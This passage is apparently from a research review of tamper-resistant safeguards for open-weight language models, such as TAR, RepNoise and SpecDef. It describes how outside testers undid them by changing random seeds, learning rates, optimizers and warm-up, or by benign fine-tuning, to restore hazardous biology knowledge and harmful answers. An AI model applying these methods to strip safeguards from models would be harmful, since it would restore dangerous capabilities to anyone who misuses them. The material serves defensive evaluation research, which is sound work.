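Step 3 involves an approximation. An exact gradient would account for how a change in the original weights alters the whole course of the attack, which is impractical to compute for a model this large. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift instead. If θ′ stands for the attacked weights, it uses

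∇_θ L_TR(θ′) ≈ ∇_θ′ L_TR(θ′)

For an attack consisting of one gradient-descent step of size η, the exact gradient would multiply the right-hand side by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix and H contains the curvatures of the attacker's loss. TAR omits the ηH term, so its updates don't target curvature directly, unlike the added terms in Nguyen and colleagues' objective. They reward weights from which the simulated attacks fail, whether through removal or obstruction.

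The six simulated attacks for biology used three mixtures of data and two step sizes, but all six used the same optimizer, updated every weight in the model, and began at their full step size. Training therefore did not directly cover attacks that differed in these last three respects.

### A spike in the attacker's loss

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An attacker who fine-tunes on text tries to lower the cross-entropy, which is −log p for each word or word fragment, where p is the probability the model gave it. Earlier work on resistant models used the obvious defence, which is to train the model so that this loss stays high during the attack.

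When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to relearn slowly, it learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps. The loss then fell quickly and stayed low for the rest of the simulated attack. The training objective had improved, but an attacker who kept going would have been slowed very little.

Averaging cross-entropy over an attack can reward a brief spike in loss, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose a developer measures the loss at 16 points along an attack. A loss of 100 at one point and 2 at the other 15 gives an average of 8.1. A steady loss of 7 would be a much better defence, but its average is lower. Tamirisa and colleagues capped the loss in their published comparison, which should have made such spikes less rewarding, but the model still affected only the beginning of the attack.

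They then replaced cross-entropy with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next words:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is highest when the model assigns every continuation the same probability. For Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 words and word fragments, the maximum is about 11.8. In the example above, a single point at this maximum and 15 points at 2 would average only 2.6, so a brief spike no longer produces a high average. Trained with this loss, the model eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

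The effect also lasted well beyond the 64 steps simulated in training. In one test in the first version of the paper, the attacker's loss stopped falling after 200 steps and never went below 7 in 1,000 steps. The same attack on a model protected by LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, reduced the loss to the level associated with recovery in under 20 steps. Simulating longer attacks during training generally made the loss plateau higher and longer.

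The plateau would be strange if the model had only lost its knowledge of biology. A cross-entropy of 7 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. Most of a biology text is ordinary English, which a model ignorant of biology could still predict fairly well, and a thousand steps of training should help it with the rest. A loss that stays this high suggests something was preventing the model from learning the text at all. The better loss had closed one loophole, but it still didn't distinguish between removing knowledge and blocking the model from learning.

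### The reported results

In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology model with 26 relearning attacks of 500 steps each, which varied in data, optimizer, step size and several other choices. They ran each attack with three random seeds and averaged the results.

After the attacks, the mean WMDP-Bio score was 35.2% for TAR, compared with 64.9% for a model unlearned with RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. Since guessing scores 25%, the attacks recovered about 22% of the original advantage over guessing for TAR and about 88% for RMU. These averages include several attacks unlike those in training, some of which used other optimizers or text the model had not seen.

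The defence reduced the model's general ability, even by the paper's own measure. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test from which the researchers had excluded related subjects, fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1 kept MMLU accuracy at 62.5% but raised the average score on the biology questions after the attacks to 39.9%.

An average can also hide the attacks that matter most. If 24 of 26 attacks leave a model at 30% and the other two restore it to 65%, the average is only 32.7%, but an attacker would use one of the two that work. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR, for example, did not withstand parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Only two of the attacks in the average used this method, while 20 were variations on retraining with the same forget-set text.

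### Patching one attack

Some of the test attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR, including one that combined training on harmless text with training on the forget set. Tamirisa and colleagues then added a short version of this attack to the simulations. With this change, the model's WMDP-Bio score after the attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

This experiment shows that TAR can train a model to resist a particular type of attack, and that doing so also helps against other types. In the first version of the paper, adding the attack to training lowered the average score across all 28 test attacks from 50.2% to 31.3%. Tamirisa and colleagues found this encouraging and suggested that future work could easily fix the weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning in the same way.

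A less encouraging reading of the same numbers is that the original training didn't remove the knowledge. Before the patch, the model had already trained against hundreds of simulated attacks on the forget set, yet one further combination of data restored most of its biology score. If the knowledge had been removed, the new attack would have had much less to recover. The patch may have removed some of what remained, or it may only have blocked another route to it. The score after the attack can't show which, and the attack was no longer an independent test because the developers had used it to improve the model.

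### Repeating the attacks with new seeds

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on the released biology model. They used TAR's own code with small corrections and ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed. In the original results, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%.

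The original figures fell within the range of the new runs. For every attack, however, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the roughly 71% that Llama 3 scored before any safeguard. Qi and colleagues found that results for RepNoise, another defence against fine-tuning, similarly depended on the seed. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also found that the same attack on TAR could succeed in one run and fail in another.

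For an attacker, a defence that works only on some runs is a matter of cost. If each run succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.2, an attacker has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, and needs five runs on average to succeed. TAR would then have multiplied the expected compute for the attack by about five. That is a modest gain when the attack takes only a few hundred or a thousand steps, and much less than a developer might infer from seeing a single run fail.

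The dependence on the seed is also evidence about whether the knowledge was removed. In these attacks, the seed determined the order of the training examples. If the model had lost the knowledge and could regain it only from the attack data, we would expect it to learn roughly the same amount whatever the order. Instead, accuracy ranged from near guessing to over 60%, which suggests that the order affected whether training worked at all.

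### What happened in the first steps

Qi and colleagues then found that in the attacks that tended to fail, the gradients became extremely large and the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps. They suspected that this instability caused large changes to the weights, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything.

They tested the idea with an attack that started more gently. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the WMDP-Bio score recovered in run after run. The new attack used about as much computation as the old one. Switching from TAR's own training program to a widely used one also made the attacks more reliable.

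This is good evidence of obstruction. Qi and colleagues predicted the weakness from how training failed, changed the attack to exploit it, and saw most of the resistance disappear. That change would not have helped if the model had failed to relearn because the knowledge was missing.

Here, overly large gradients obstructed relearning, whereas in the one-weight model above, relearning was slow because the gradients were too small. This is closer to the two-signal model, where too large a step in the steep direction made the error grow. When the steep region surrounds only the starting point, an attacker needs small steps only until the model leaves that region.

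These attacks used a version of Adam as the optimizer, so the full explanation is probably more complicated. Adam limits how far each weight moves even when the gradient is huge, but a move of normal size can still do a lot of damage where the loss is steep. Adam's running record of past gradients could then prolong the problem by shrinking later moves. If one early gradient were a hundred times larger than all the later ones, the moves would still be about seven times smaller than normal 200 steps later, with Adam's usual settings. This would produce a spike followed by a long plateau, much like the curves the two groups reported. That this happened with TAR is still a conjecture.

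The spike's return is striking because Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected cross-entropy as a training loss after the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack. With the entropy loss, the simulated attacks failed from beginning to end, but the released model still seems to have relied on disrupting the first steps. An early disruption could ruin the rest of a simulated attack because every attack began at full step size and ended after 64 steps. The simulations did not test whether a more careful attacker would get past it.

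### Was any of the knowledge gone?

The earlier of the two TAR biology models clearly still had some of the knowledge, because Qi and colleagues raised its score without retraining it. It scored 24.0% in the standard test format and 39.8% when they added only the marker that normally opens a text. It scored above 45% when they put the questions in Llama 3's chat format and read the model's full written answers.

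The later model did not have this weakness. Its score stayed close to guessing in every format Qi and colleagues tried, so they retrained it on the retain set alone. The retain set was the material TAR was supposed to preserve, so it should not have contained the hazardous knowledge. The WMDP-Bio score still recovered most of the way. Qi and colleagues concluded that the model had kept the information, using the same reasoning that Siddiqui and colleagues applied to forgotten pictures.

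The conclusion is probably right, but nobody ran the same retraining on a reference model that had never learned the biology, a control that Siddiqui and colleagues had. The retain set came from text that a language model had sorted into cellular biology and everything else. Such sorting makes mistakes, and the developers had already found a good deal of biology in the retain set they used to train the earlier model. Some of the recovery could therefore have come from biology that remained in the data.

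In one of the original experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues retrained the earlier biology model on economics text. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its WMDP-Bio score stayed at 24.0%. So not every kind of harmless retraining restored the biology knowledge. But the economics training used smaller steps than most of the biology attacks, and they did not check whether the score changed in another question format. The two results can both be right if recovery requires text fairly close to biology, or larger changes to the weights.

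Tamirisa and colleagues also trained a version of TAR without the initial safeguard, using only simulated attacks. Before any retraining, it scored 47.3% on WMDP-Bio, far above guessing, so it still showed much of the knowledge. Its score after retraining averaged 46.9% across the 28 attacks in the first version of the paper. On average, then, retraining on biology brought it no closer to the undefended model's 70.5%.

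A tester who looked only at the gain from retraining would have rated this model extremely resistant. The score fell by 23 points before retraining began, so training against attacks may have removed some knowledge. But that training also stopped the remaining knowledge from helping the model relearn what was missing. In the complete method, Random Mapping hid the knowledge and the simulated attacks made it hard to bring back. Neither stage included a direct test of whether the weights still held the knowledge.

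The experiments show that a more stable attack could recover most of the knowledge. This rules out the simplest reading of the original results, that low scores after retraining meant the model no longer had it. TAR may still have removed some knowledge, because the best runs in the five-seed tests ended somewhat below the original model's score. That gap could also reflect damage to the model or too little retraining. The loss and gradient curves don't show where in the network the obstruction lies.

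### Damage that MMLU did not show

Qi and colleagues also tested the two biology models on a wider set of tasks and found far more damage than the fall in MMLU had suggested.

| Test | Undefended Llama 3 | Earlier TAR model | Later TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
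| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 74.4% to under 5% for both models, and many of the answers were nonsense. Most of this damage had not shown up on MMLU, which only checks which of four letters the model assigns the highest probability. A model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph can still choose the right letter reasonably often, but solving a mathematics problem requires many correct words in a row.

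The later model revealed less in the hazardous-biology tests, but the damage extended to harmless biology. When asked basic questions such as what microbiology is, it often produced garbled text. Qi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a separate language model to predict. Average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the earlier TAR model and 16.4 for the later one.

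The last row of the table shows an effect in the opposite direction, with both TAR models answering more harmful requests than the original model. TAR's biology training was not designed to preserve the model's tendency to refuse, and it seems to have weakened it.

These side effects complicate any comparison of relearning speeds. A developer can make almost any model hard to retrain by damaging it enough, for example by overwriting its weights with noise. Tamirisa and colleagues recognized this and used MMLU to guard against it. MMLU detected some damage, but not the collapse in writing and reasoning, so training could degrade those abilities with little effect on the score. In the objective J above, the measured damage C was much smaller than the real damage.

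### The reply and the revised claims

Tamirisa and colleagues responded with an explanation, a new model and a narrower claim. They explained that training and attacks in the original experiments had used overlapping data orders. An attack that presents examples in an order the model met during training partly repeats what the model was trained to resist, so its failure is weak evidence about attacks that use a new order. Qi and colleagues had found a likely technical cause of the overlap: TAR's software could replace a random order with a fixed one or ignore the seed the experimenter had chosen.

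The new model was the later one in the table. Tamirisa and colleagues had found many biology-related passages in the retain set, so the earlier model had been learning to keep some of what it was supposed to forget. They removed the passages and retrained the model. This explains why the later model no longer revealed biology knowledge in the chat format, but not the results with new seeds, because Qi and colleagues obtained those with the later model.

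The paper's claim also changed. The first version said that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but the revised version reduced that to hundreds.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology attacks in the average | 28 | 26 |
| Longest attack | 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| TAR's WMDP-Bio score before the attacks | 24.0% | 28.1% |
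| TAR's average score after the attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| RMU's average score after the attacks | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| TAR's MMLU accuracy before the attacks | 54.9% | 54.7% |

Although the revised tests were shorter, RMU did worse on them than on the original set, and TAR's advantage over RMU grew slightly. On average, TAR still made relearning much harder in its developers' own tests, but the revision dropped the claim that this resistance would last for thousands of steps. Even the remaining claim depends on how the attacker trains, since Qi and colleagues' gentler attack reliably restored most of the score in 1,000 steps.

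Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance in general raises the initial effort an attack requires, but that attackers can eventually get around it. They add that a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, so a weakness found later is permanent.

### TAR for refusals

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained a version of TAR to keep refusing harmful requests after an attacker has retrained it. The algorithm is the same, but L_TR now rewards the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer at each point along the simulated attack. The gain was smaller than for biology. After retraining, 63.9% of attempts to get a harmful answer from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model. Before retraining, however, attempts succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary one (14.7%).

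*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later tested the released refusal model under a stricter procedure. For each type of attack, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. It scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to how willing, specific and convincing they were. The worst attack on ordinary Llama 3 scored 0.88, and TAR reduced this by 0.12.

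The training again caused a large loss of general ability. Even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with about 0.45 for ordinary Llama 3. Some of the gap came from answers that weren't in the required format, but most of it came from wrong answers. The loss of ability may also explain part of the improvement in safety, because a weaker model writes less specific and convincing answers even when it doesn't refuse.

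When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR models themselves, the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one Llama 3 model, but TAR had no effect on the other two models they tried. They also tuned a separate implementation of TAR against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and very few harmful examples. On the same Llama 3 model, this lowered the score after the weak attack from 0.39 to 0.22, but the score after the full-strength version was still at least 0.82.

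## Do other reported gains survive a change of seed, learning rate or optimizer?

Most other reported gains do not survive a new random seed, a higher learning rate or a different optimizer. When outside testers made these changes to their attacks, much of the reported resistance shrank to a delay of a few dozen steps. Some developers had trained their models to pass the test, but often they had just tried too few attacks. Only some of the experiments show which cause was responsible.

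### RepNoise and the order of the examples

Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise (representation noising) in 2024 to stop people from fine-tuning a model into answering harmful questions. It trains the model to minimize

L = L_retain − αL_forget + βL_noise

L_retain is the ordinary loss on harmless text. L_forget is the loss on harmful questions and answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. L_noise measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful text are from random noise, and α and β set how much each term counts. If every layer turns a harmful question into noise, the later layers should have no information they can use to produce an answer. Unlike TAR, RepNoise doesn't simulate attacks during training. In its developers' tests, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

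Those tests always presented the examples in the same order, because the code didn't shuffle them, and the model always gave its most likely answer. Repeating an attack therefore gave the same result every time, which made a single result look more dependable than it was. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 model after the same attack. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs. Qi and colleagues could reproduce them by turning shuffling off again, so the original results were correct for the one order of the data that had been tested.

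Training programs pad short examples with filler so that all the examples in a batch have the same length, and they should ignore the filler when computing the loss. The original RepNoise attack code also mistakenly computed the loss on the filler and the question, as well as on the harmful answer, so part of each update taught the model nothing an attacker would want. With a widely used training program, which handled the loss differently, the attack succeeded more consistently and left the model as vulnerable as the undefended one.

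Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples. One set gave the model a new persona and tone, and another contained ordinary questions and answers. Both largely restored its harmful answers. Since neither set contained harmful answers, this is good evidence that RepNoise had only suppressed them.

### Nine defences at five learning rates

RepNoise's developers had warned that high learning rates could break it. In the paper that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues measured how vulnerable RepNoise and other defences were to such rates. They trained each of nine defended Llama 3 models on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on 255 others. Every attack used a version of Adam, at five learning rates from the smallest at which an undefended model still learned to the largest at which it stayed stable.

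Representation rerouting (RR) disrupts the internal activations that lead to harmful answers, and ELM erases a chosen concept. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO. NPO-SAM extends NPO with a search for flat regions of the loss, which is meant to make relearning harder.

Each cell in the table gives the number of steps before a run ended, with the accuracy at that point in brackets, both averaged over three seeds. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model broke down, or after 510 steps, so "510 (46.8%)" means that no run passed 60%. A low step count indicates a successful attack only if the accuracy beside it is high, because runs also ended early when the model broke down.

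| Model | Accuracy at start | Lowest rate | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 20 (61.8%) | 20 (62.9%) | 10 (60.9%) |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 33 (63.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (62.1%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 (59.5%) | 33 (60.9%) | 30 (63.9%) | 23 (61.0%) | 23 (64.3%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 33 (62.6%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
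| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (61.6%) | 30 (62.7%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 510 (49.9%) | 63 (60.7%) | 43 (62.9%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (61.8%) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 (61.3%) | 46 (61.2%) | 40 (61.6%) | 46 (63.1%) |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 510 (45.6%) | 73 (60.5%) | 46 (61.7%) | 43 (62.6%) | 63 (65.1%) |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 (57.4%) | 90 (61.8%) | 70 (61.6%) | 50 (62.4%) |
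| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 76 (62.0%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |

At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine defended models lasted the full 510 steps. At the highest, each of the nine reached 60% in 66 steps or fewer on average. The undefended model needed only 10 steps, so some resistance remained, but a delay of 10 to 56 steps would barely hinder an attacker.

The lowest rate was a poor test because it was barely usable. At any smaller rate, no run reached the target within 510 steps. The lowest rate also helped the defences more than slower training alone would explain. It is a fifth of the second rate, so if recovery time were inversely proportional to the rate, RMU's recovery would have taken 200 steps instead of the 40 it took at the second rate. RMU had not reached 60% after 510 steps, while the undefended model slowed down by a factor of only about three. A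 developer who tested RMU only at the lowest rate would have seen a strong defence, although it offered almost none at the second.

The averages also hide differences between seeds. With gradient difference, recovery took 223 steps on average at the second learning rate, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit one run that lasted all 510 steps without recovering and two that recovered after about 80, so an attacker whose first attempt failed would have needed only one more.

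Reaching 60% doesn't by itself prove that a model had kept the knowledge. The undefended model, which had nothing removed, scored only 48.2% before training, so training on the questions must have taught it something, perhaps just how to handle the format. The table is much better evidence that the defences failed to block training than that they failed to remove information.

Rosati and colleagues found the same dependence on learning rate when they trained models to answer harmful questions. They counted the steps until a classifier flagged more than 60% of a model's answers as harmful. At the lowest rate, the classifier flagged only 9.8% of the RepNoise model's answers after 2,597 steps, whereas an undefended Llama 3 model passed the threshold after 293. At the highest rate, the RepNoise model passed it after 63 steps and the undefended model after 40. RepNoise's advantage shrank from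 at least about ninefold to less than twofold, though the comparison is rough because the released RepNoise model derives from the older Llama 2.

The TAR model also lasted 2,597 steps at the lowest learning rate, but by then the classifier was flagging 58.1% of its answers. It would have tied with RepNoise on hitting time alone, although it was within two points of the failure threshold.

### What a different optimizer changed

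Rosati and colleagues also attacked the defended models with AdaHessian and Sophia, two optimizers that estimate curvature and correct for it. They found both "very effective" against the defences, often more so than Adam. The next table compares steps to 60% at matching learning rates. The AdaHessian runs could last up to 765 steps, and averages that include unfinished runs understate the recovery time.

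| Model | Adam, lowest rate | AdaHessian, lowest rate | Adam, second rate | Sophia, second rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 146 | 30 | 26 |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 65 | 40 | 40 |
| RR | 300 | 140 | 33 | 36 |
| RMU | over 510 | 183 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO | over 510 | 467 | 66 | 60 |
| Gradient difference | over 510 | 553 | 223 | 73 |
| TAR | over 510 | broke down | 126 | 86 |

The same learning rate can have quite different effects in two optimizers, so a fair comparison has to include the undefended model. On that model, AdaHessian took 146 steps and Adam took 93, so AdaHessian was not simply a stronger attack. Yet it brought the RepNoise model to 60% in 65 steps, while Adam had failed to do so in 510. With AdaHessian, the defended model reached the target sooner than the undefended one. The RepNoise figure seems to come from only two runs, but the difference is far larger than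 the spread between them. Much of RepNoise's apparent resistance was therefore specific to Adam at a low learning rate.

Sophia's results are less striking. At the second learning rate, it clearly beat Adam only on gradient difference and TAR, and was about as fast as Adam on the other models. AdaHessian did not always succeed either. At its lowest rate, two of the three runs against gradient difference appear to have used all 765 steps. The TAR model broke down in every AdaHessian run, at all three rates tried, with accuracy close to guessing. Rosati and colleagues count a breakdown as a success for the defence because an attacker wants a working model. That is reasonable for a single attack, but this attacker could have switched to Sophia and recovered 62% accuracy in 86 steps.

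They also tried Muon, which makes an update equally large in every direction of a weight matrix. It mostly failed against the defended models. They suggest this is because the defences do not rely on large differences in curvature, which Muon is good at overcoming. The evidence for this is weak, because Muon also had trouble with the undefended model, which reached only 52% and 54% on average at the lower two of Muon's three learning rates.

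Other measurements in the same work help explain how these methods slow training. None of the defended models had unusually large weights, so the defenses were not using SpecDef's kind of rescaling. When RepNoise, NPO and gradient difference resisted successfully, the gradients became very small and the loss stopped changing, as if on a plateau. Rosati and colleagues then applied a mild function-preserving rescaling to the defended models to increase the curvature, and attacked them again at a learning rate they had previously withstood. The RepNoise model, which had failed to reach 60% in 510 steps, now reached it in 26, and the RMU model did so in 23. The rescaling added no knowledge, so the knowledge or the capacity to learn it quickly must already have been there. But it also sped up the undefended model, from 100 steps to 20. Since rescaling acts like a change of step size, this result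 partly repeats the one from the learning-rate table.

### Letting the attacker search

Hossain and colleagues included the search for a better attack in their benchmark, TamperBench, which tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests. They tested 21 models, nearly all with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, against nine kinds of attack. Four were ordinary fine-tuning on harmful or harmless data, training either all the weights or a small added set. One used harmful data in other languages, and three combined harmful fine-tuning with known tricks for getting round refusals. The last disturbed the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

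For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while keeping most of the model's general ability. One type of attack was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who used it alone would have underestimated the danger for the other seven. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to attack.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, yet the average harmfulness score stayed at 0.70 or above. These rebuilt versions used default settings from the original papers, which might not suit every model. But the released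 version of another defence, CRL, did not lower the average score after malicious attacks, which was 0.85 with and without it. It did lower the average after fine-tuning on harmless data, from 0.35 to 0.26.

Hossain and colleagues tuned a second defence, Booster, against the same weakened attack they had used to tune TAR. Booster tries to reduce how much a harmful training step can change the model. They tried 40 versions of the weak attack on each undefended model and picked the most damaging, then searched for the defence settings that best withstood it. Finally, they let the attacker search again, at both weak and full strength.

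Booster improved the most. Tuning lowered its harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. The attacker had searched again, so the gain did not depend on one fixed set of attack settings. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of the six combinations of model and defence. But every version scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack. A developer who ran only the weak test would have seen Booster become safer and less damaging on the Qwen model, and would have missed that it offered almost no protection against a determined attacker.

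### Scoring the whole training run

A score taken only at the end of an attack treats a model that held out for 400 steps like one that failed after 50. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore score models throughout the attack. At each step t they multiply two quantities:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is the proportion of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up the product of safety and capability over the whole run. This product was measured every 100 steps during 500-step attacks, and the published scores appear to be averages per step.

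Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 while their safety falls abruptly from 0.7 to 0.4. The average score is 0.384 if the fall comes at step 400 and 0.258 if it comes at step 50. Multiplying capability by safety also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another.

Among eleven models, TAR came last with 0.145, or 0.161 in the paper's text. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Ignorance of biology can't explain either figure. A model that guessed would get about 75% of the WMDP-Bio questions wrong, but TAR got about 92% wrong. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, which fits the garbled text that Qi and colleagues saw.

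The integral is less useful for comparing defences that leave a model working. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its internal activations, scored 0.321. An undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, and an undefended Phi-3 model scored highest, at 0.358. With 100 questions per test, the 0.005 gap between the two Llama models could easily be chance, and models that knew less biology to begin with have an advantage. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that scores stay stable when they vary the attack settings, but any delay that leaves general ability intact raises the integral, whether it comes from removal or obstruction.

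### Too few tests, or training for the test?

Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which observed that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. In tests by outsiders, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. Research on such defences has continued since then, including a May 2026 paper by Zloczower and colleagues.

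One explanation for the gap is that developers try only a few attacks, report the results accurately and miss the attacks that would have worked. Another is that they train or tune the model against those few attacks, which improves its score on them without making it much harder to attack in other ways. Running more attacks would correct the first problem, but not the second if developers then tuned their defences against the new attacks too.

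The learning-rate comparison points mainly to under-testing. RMU, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO are unlearning methods with no term for resisting retraining, yet all four lasted 510 steps at the lowest learning rate and failed quickly at the highest. Training for slow relearning therefore can't explain this pattern.

Comparing NPO with NPO-SAM comes closer to isolating the effect of such training. If NPO-SAM had only learned to pass an easy test, we would expect a clear advantage at the lowest learning rate that disappeared at higher ones. It did do better at the lowest rate, where its runs ended at 45.6% against 50.6% for NPO. It lasted between zero and seven steps longer at the next three rates and 17 steps longer at the highest, where the spread between seeds was about as large. These results suggest a small benefit, though they can't rule out some selection for low learning rates.

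For RepNoise, the evidence fits either explanation. Its training simulated no attacks, so the model could not have learned to resist a particular order of examples. But its developers could have tried several versions and released one that happened to do well with the fixed order. If they had, the published harmfulness scores should tend to fall at the low end of the range that Qi and colleagues found with new orders. One low score would be weak evidence of this, since even without any selection the original run would be the lowest of six about one time in six, but a consistent pattern across many attacks would be stronger evidence. The change of optimizer doesn't separate the explanations, because RepNoise's developers had tested it with Adam, and under both explanations an attack with an unfamiliar optimizer might work better.

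The evidence for selection is stronger for TAR, whose training and test attacks had used overlapping data orders. The Booster experiment gives the most direct evidence, because Hossain and colleagues did the selecting themselves and could compare the same defence before and after. The tuned version did much better against the weak attack they had used to choose it, but still failed against the stronger one. The default version had also failed against the stronger attack, so success against the weak attack was not a good guide to success against the stronger one even before tuning. Tuning made the difference between the two results much larger.

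## Can a model pass every held-out optimizer and still keep the behaviour?

A model can withstand several optimizers that weren't used to design its defence and still contain everything it did before. The clearest example is SpecDef (spectral deformation), which quickly rewrites some of a model's weights while leaving its outputs practically the same. Earlier defences mostly failed when testers raised the learning rate or switched optimizers. A Llama model with a strong enough version of SpecDef broke down when trained with Adam, Muon, Sophia or AdaHessian at every learning rate in the tests. However, SpecDef removes no knowledge, and Rosati and colleagues, who designed it, proved that an informed attacker can undo it.

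### How curvature limits the learning rate

In the two-signal model, the steepest direction limited the step size. More generally, if λ is the largest curvature of a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent is stable only when the step size η satisfies

η < 2/λ

Real networks roughly follow the same rule. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021), image classifiers that trained successfully ended with a largest curvature near or below 2/η, while one that started with high curvature diverged within three steps.

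An attacker can respond to high curvature by lowering the learning rate, but only up to a point. Computers store weights with a limited number of digits, so a very small update can be lost to rounding. If a weight is stored as 0.0200 with three significant digits, adding 0.000001 leaves it unchanged. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at rates below about one millionth. SpecDef is designed to raise the curvature until every learning rate low enough to be stable is too low to have any effect.

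Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow an attacker down. One was to place the model in a bad local minimum, a region of high loss from which gradient descent can't escape. Such regions are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The other was to move the weights far away from any harmful solution. Earlier attempts had failed, and fine-tuning usually finds a solution close to where it starts.

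The SpecDef paper supports its choice of curvature with classical results on how many steps training needs. For a convex loss, the maximum number of steps that Nesterov's accelerated gradient method needs grows with the square root of the largest curvature, so raising the curvature 10,000-fold raises that maximum a hundredfold. But training may take fewer steps than the maximum, which is the weakness that Nguyen and colleagues found in arguments from the condition number. The stability limit is a better reason to expect SpecDef to work, because it rules out large steps.

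### How SpecDef raises the curvature

A weight matrix W stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. The amounts are its singular values, and any matrix can be written as

W = UΣVᵀ

where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ holds the singular values. SpecDef uses this form in three steps:

1. Choose a few weight matrices. In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues picked five layers at random.
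2. Multiply the largest singular values of each matrix by a number α. This replaces Σ with a larger Σ̃ and W with W̃ = UΣ̃Vᵀ. They enlarged the top 25 singular values.
3. Insert a compensating layer, C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ, directly after the enlarged one. It shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

Because UᵀU is the identity matrix, the two layers together do exactly what the original layer did:

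CW̃ = UΣΣ̃⁻¹UᵀUΣ̃Vᵀ = UΣVᵀ = W

The procedure needs no data or training, and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights. Apart from rounding errors, it can't remove information, because anyone can recover W by multiplying the two new matrices. In Deeb and Roger's terms, the mutual information between the weights and any fact stays the same.

The compensation preserves the outputs but not the way the model trains. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest curvature, which in simplified form is

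λ ≥ a · σ₁(W) · b · r

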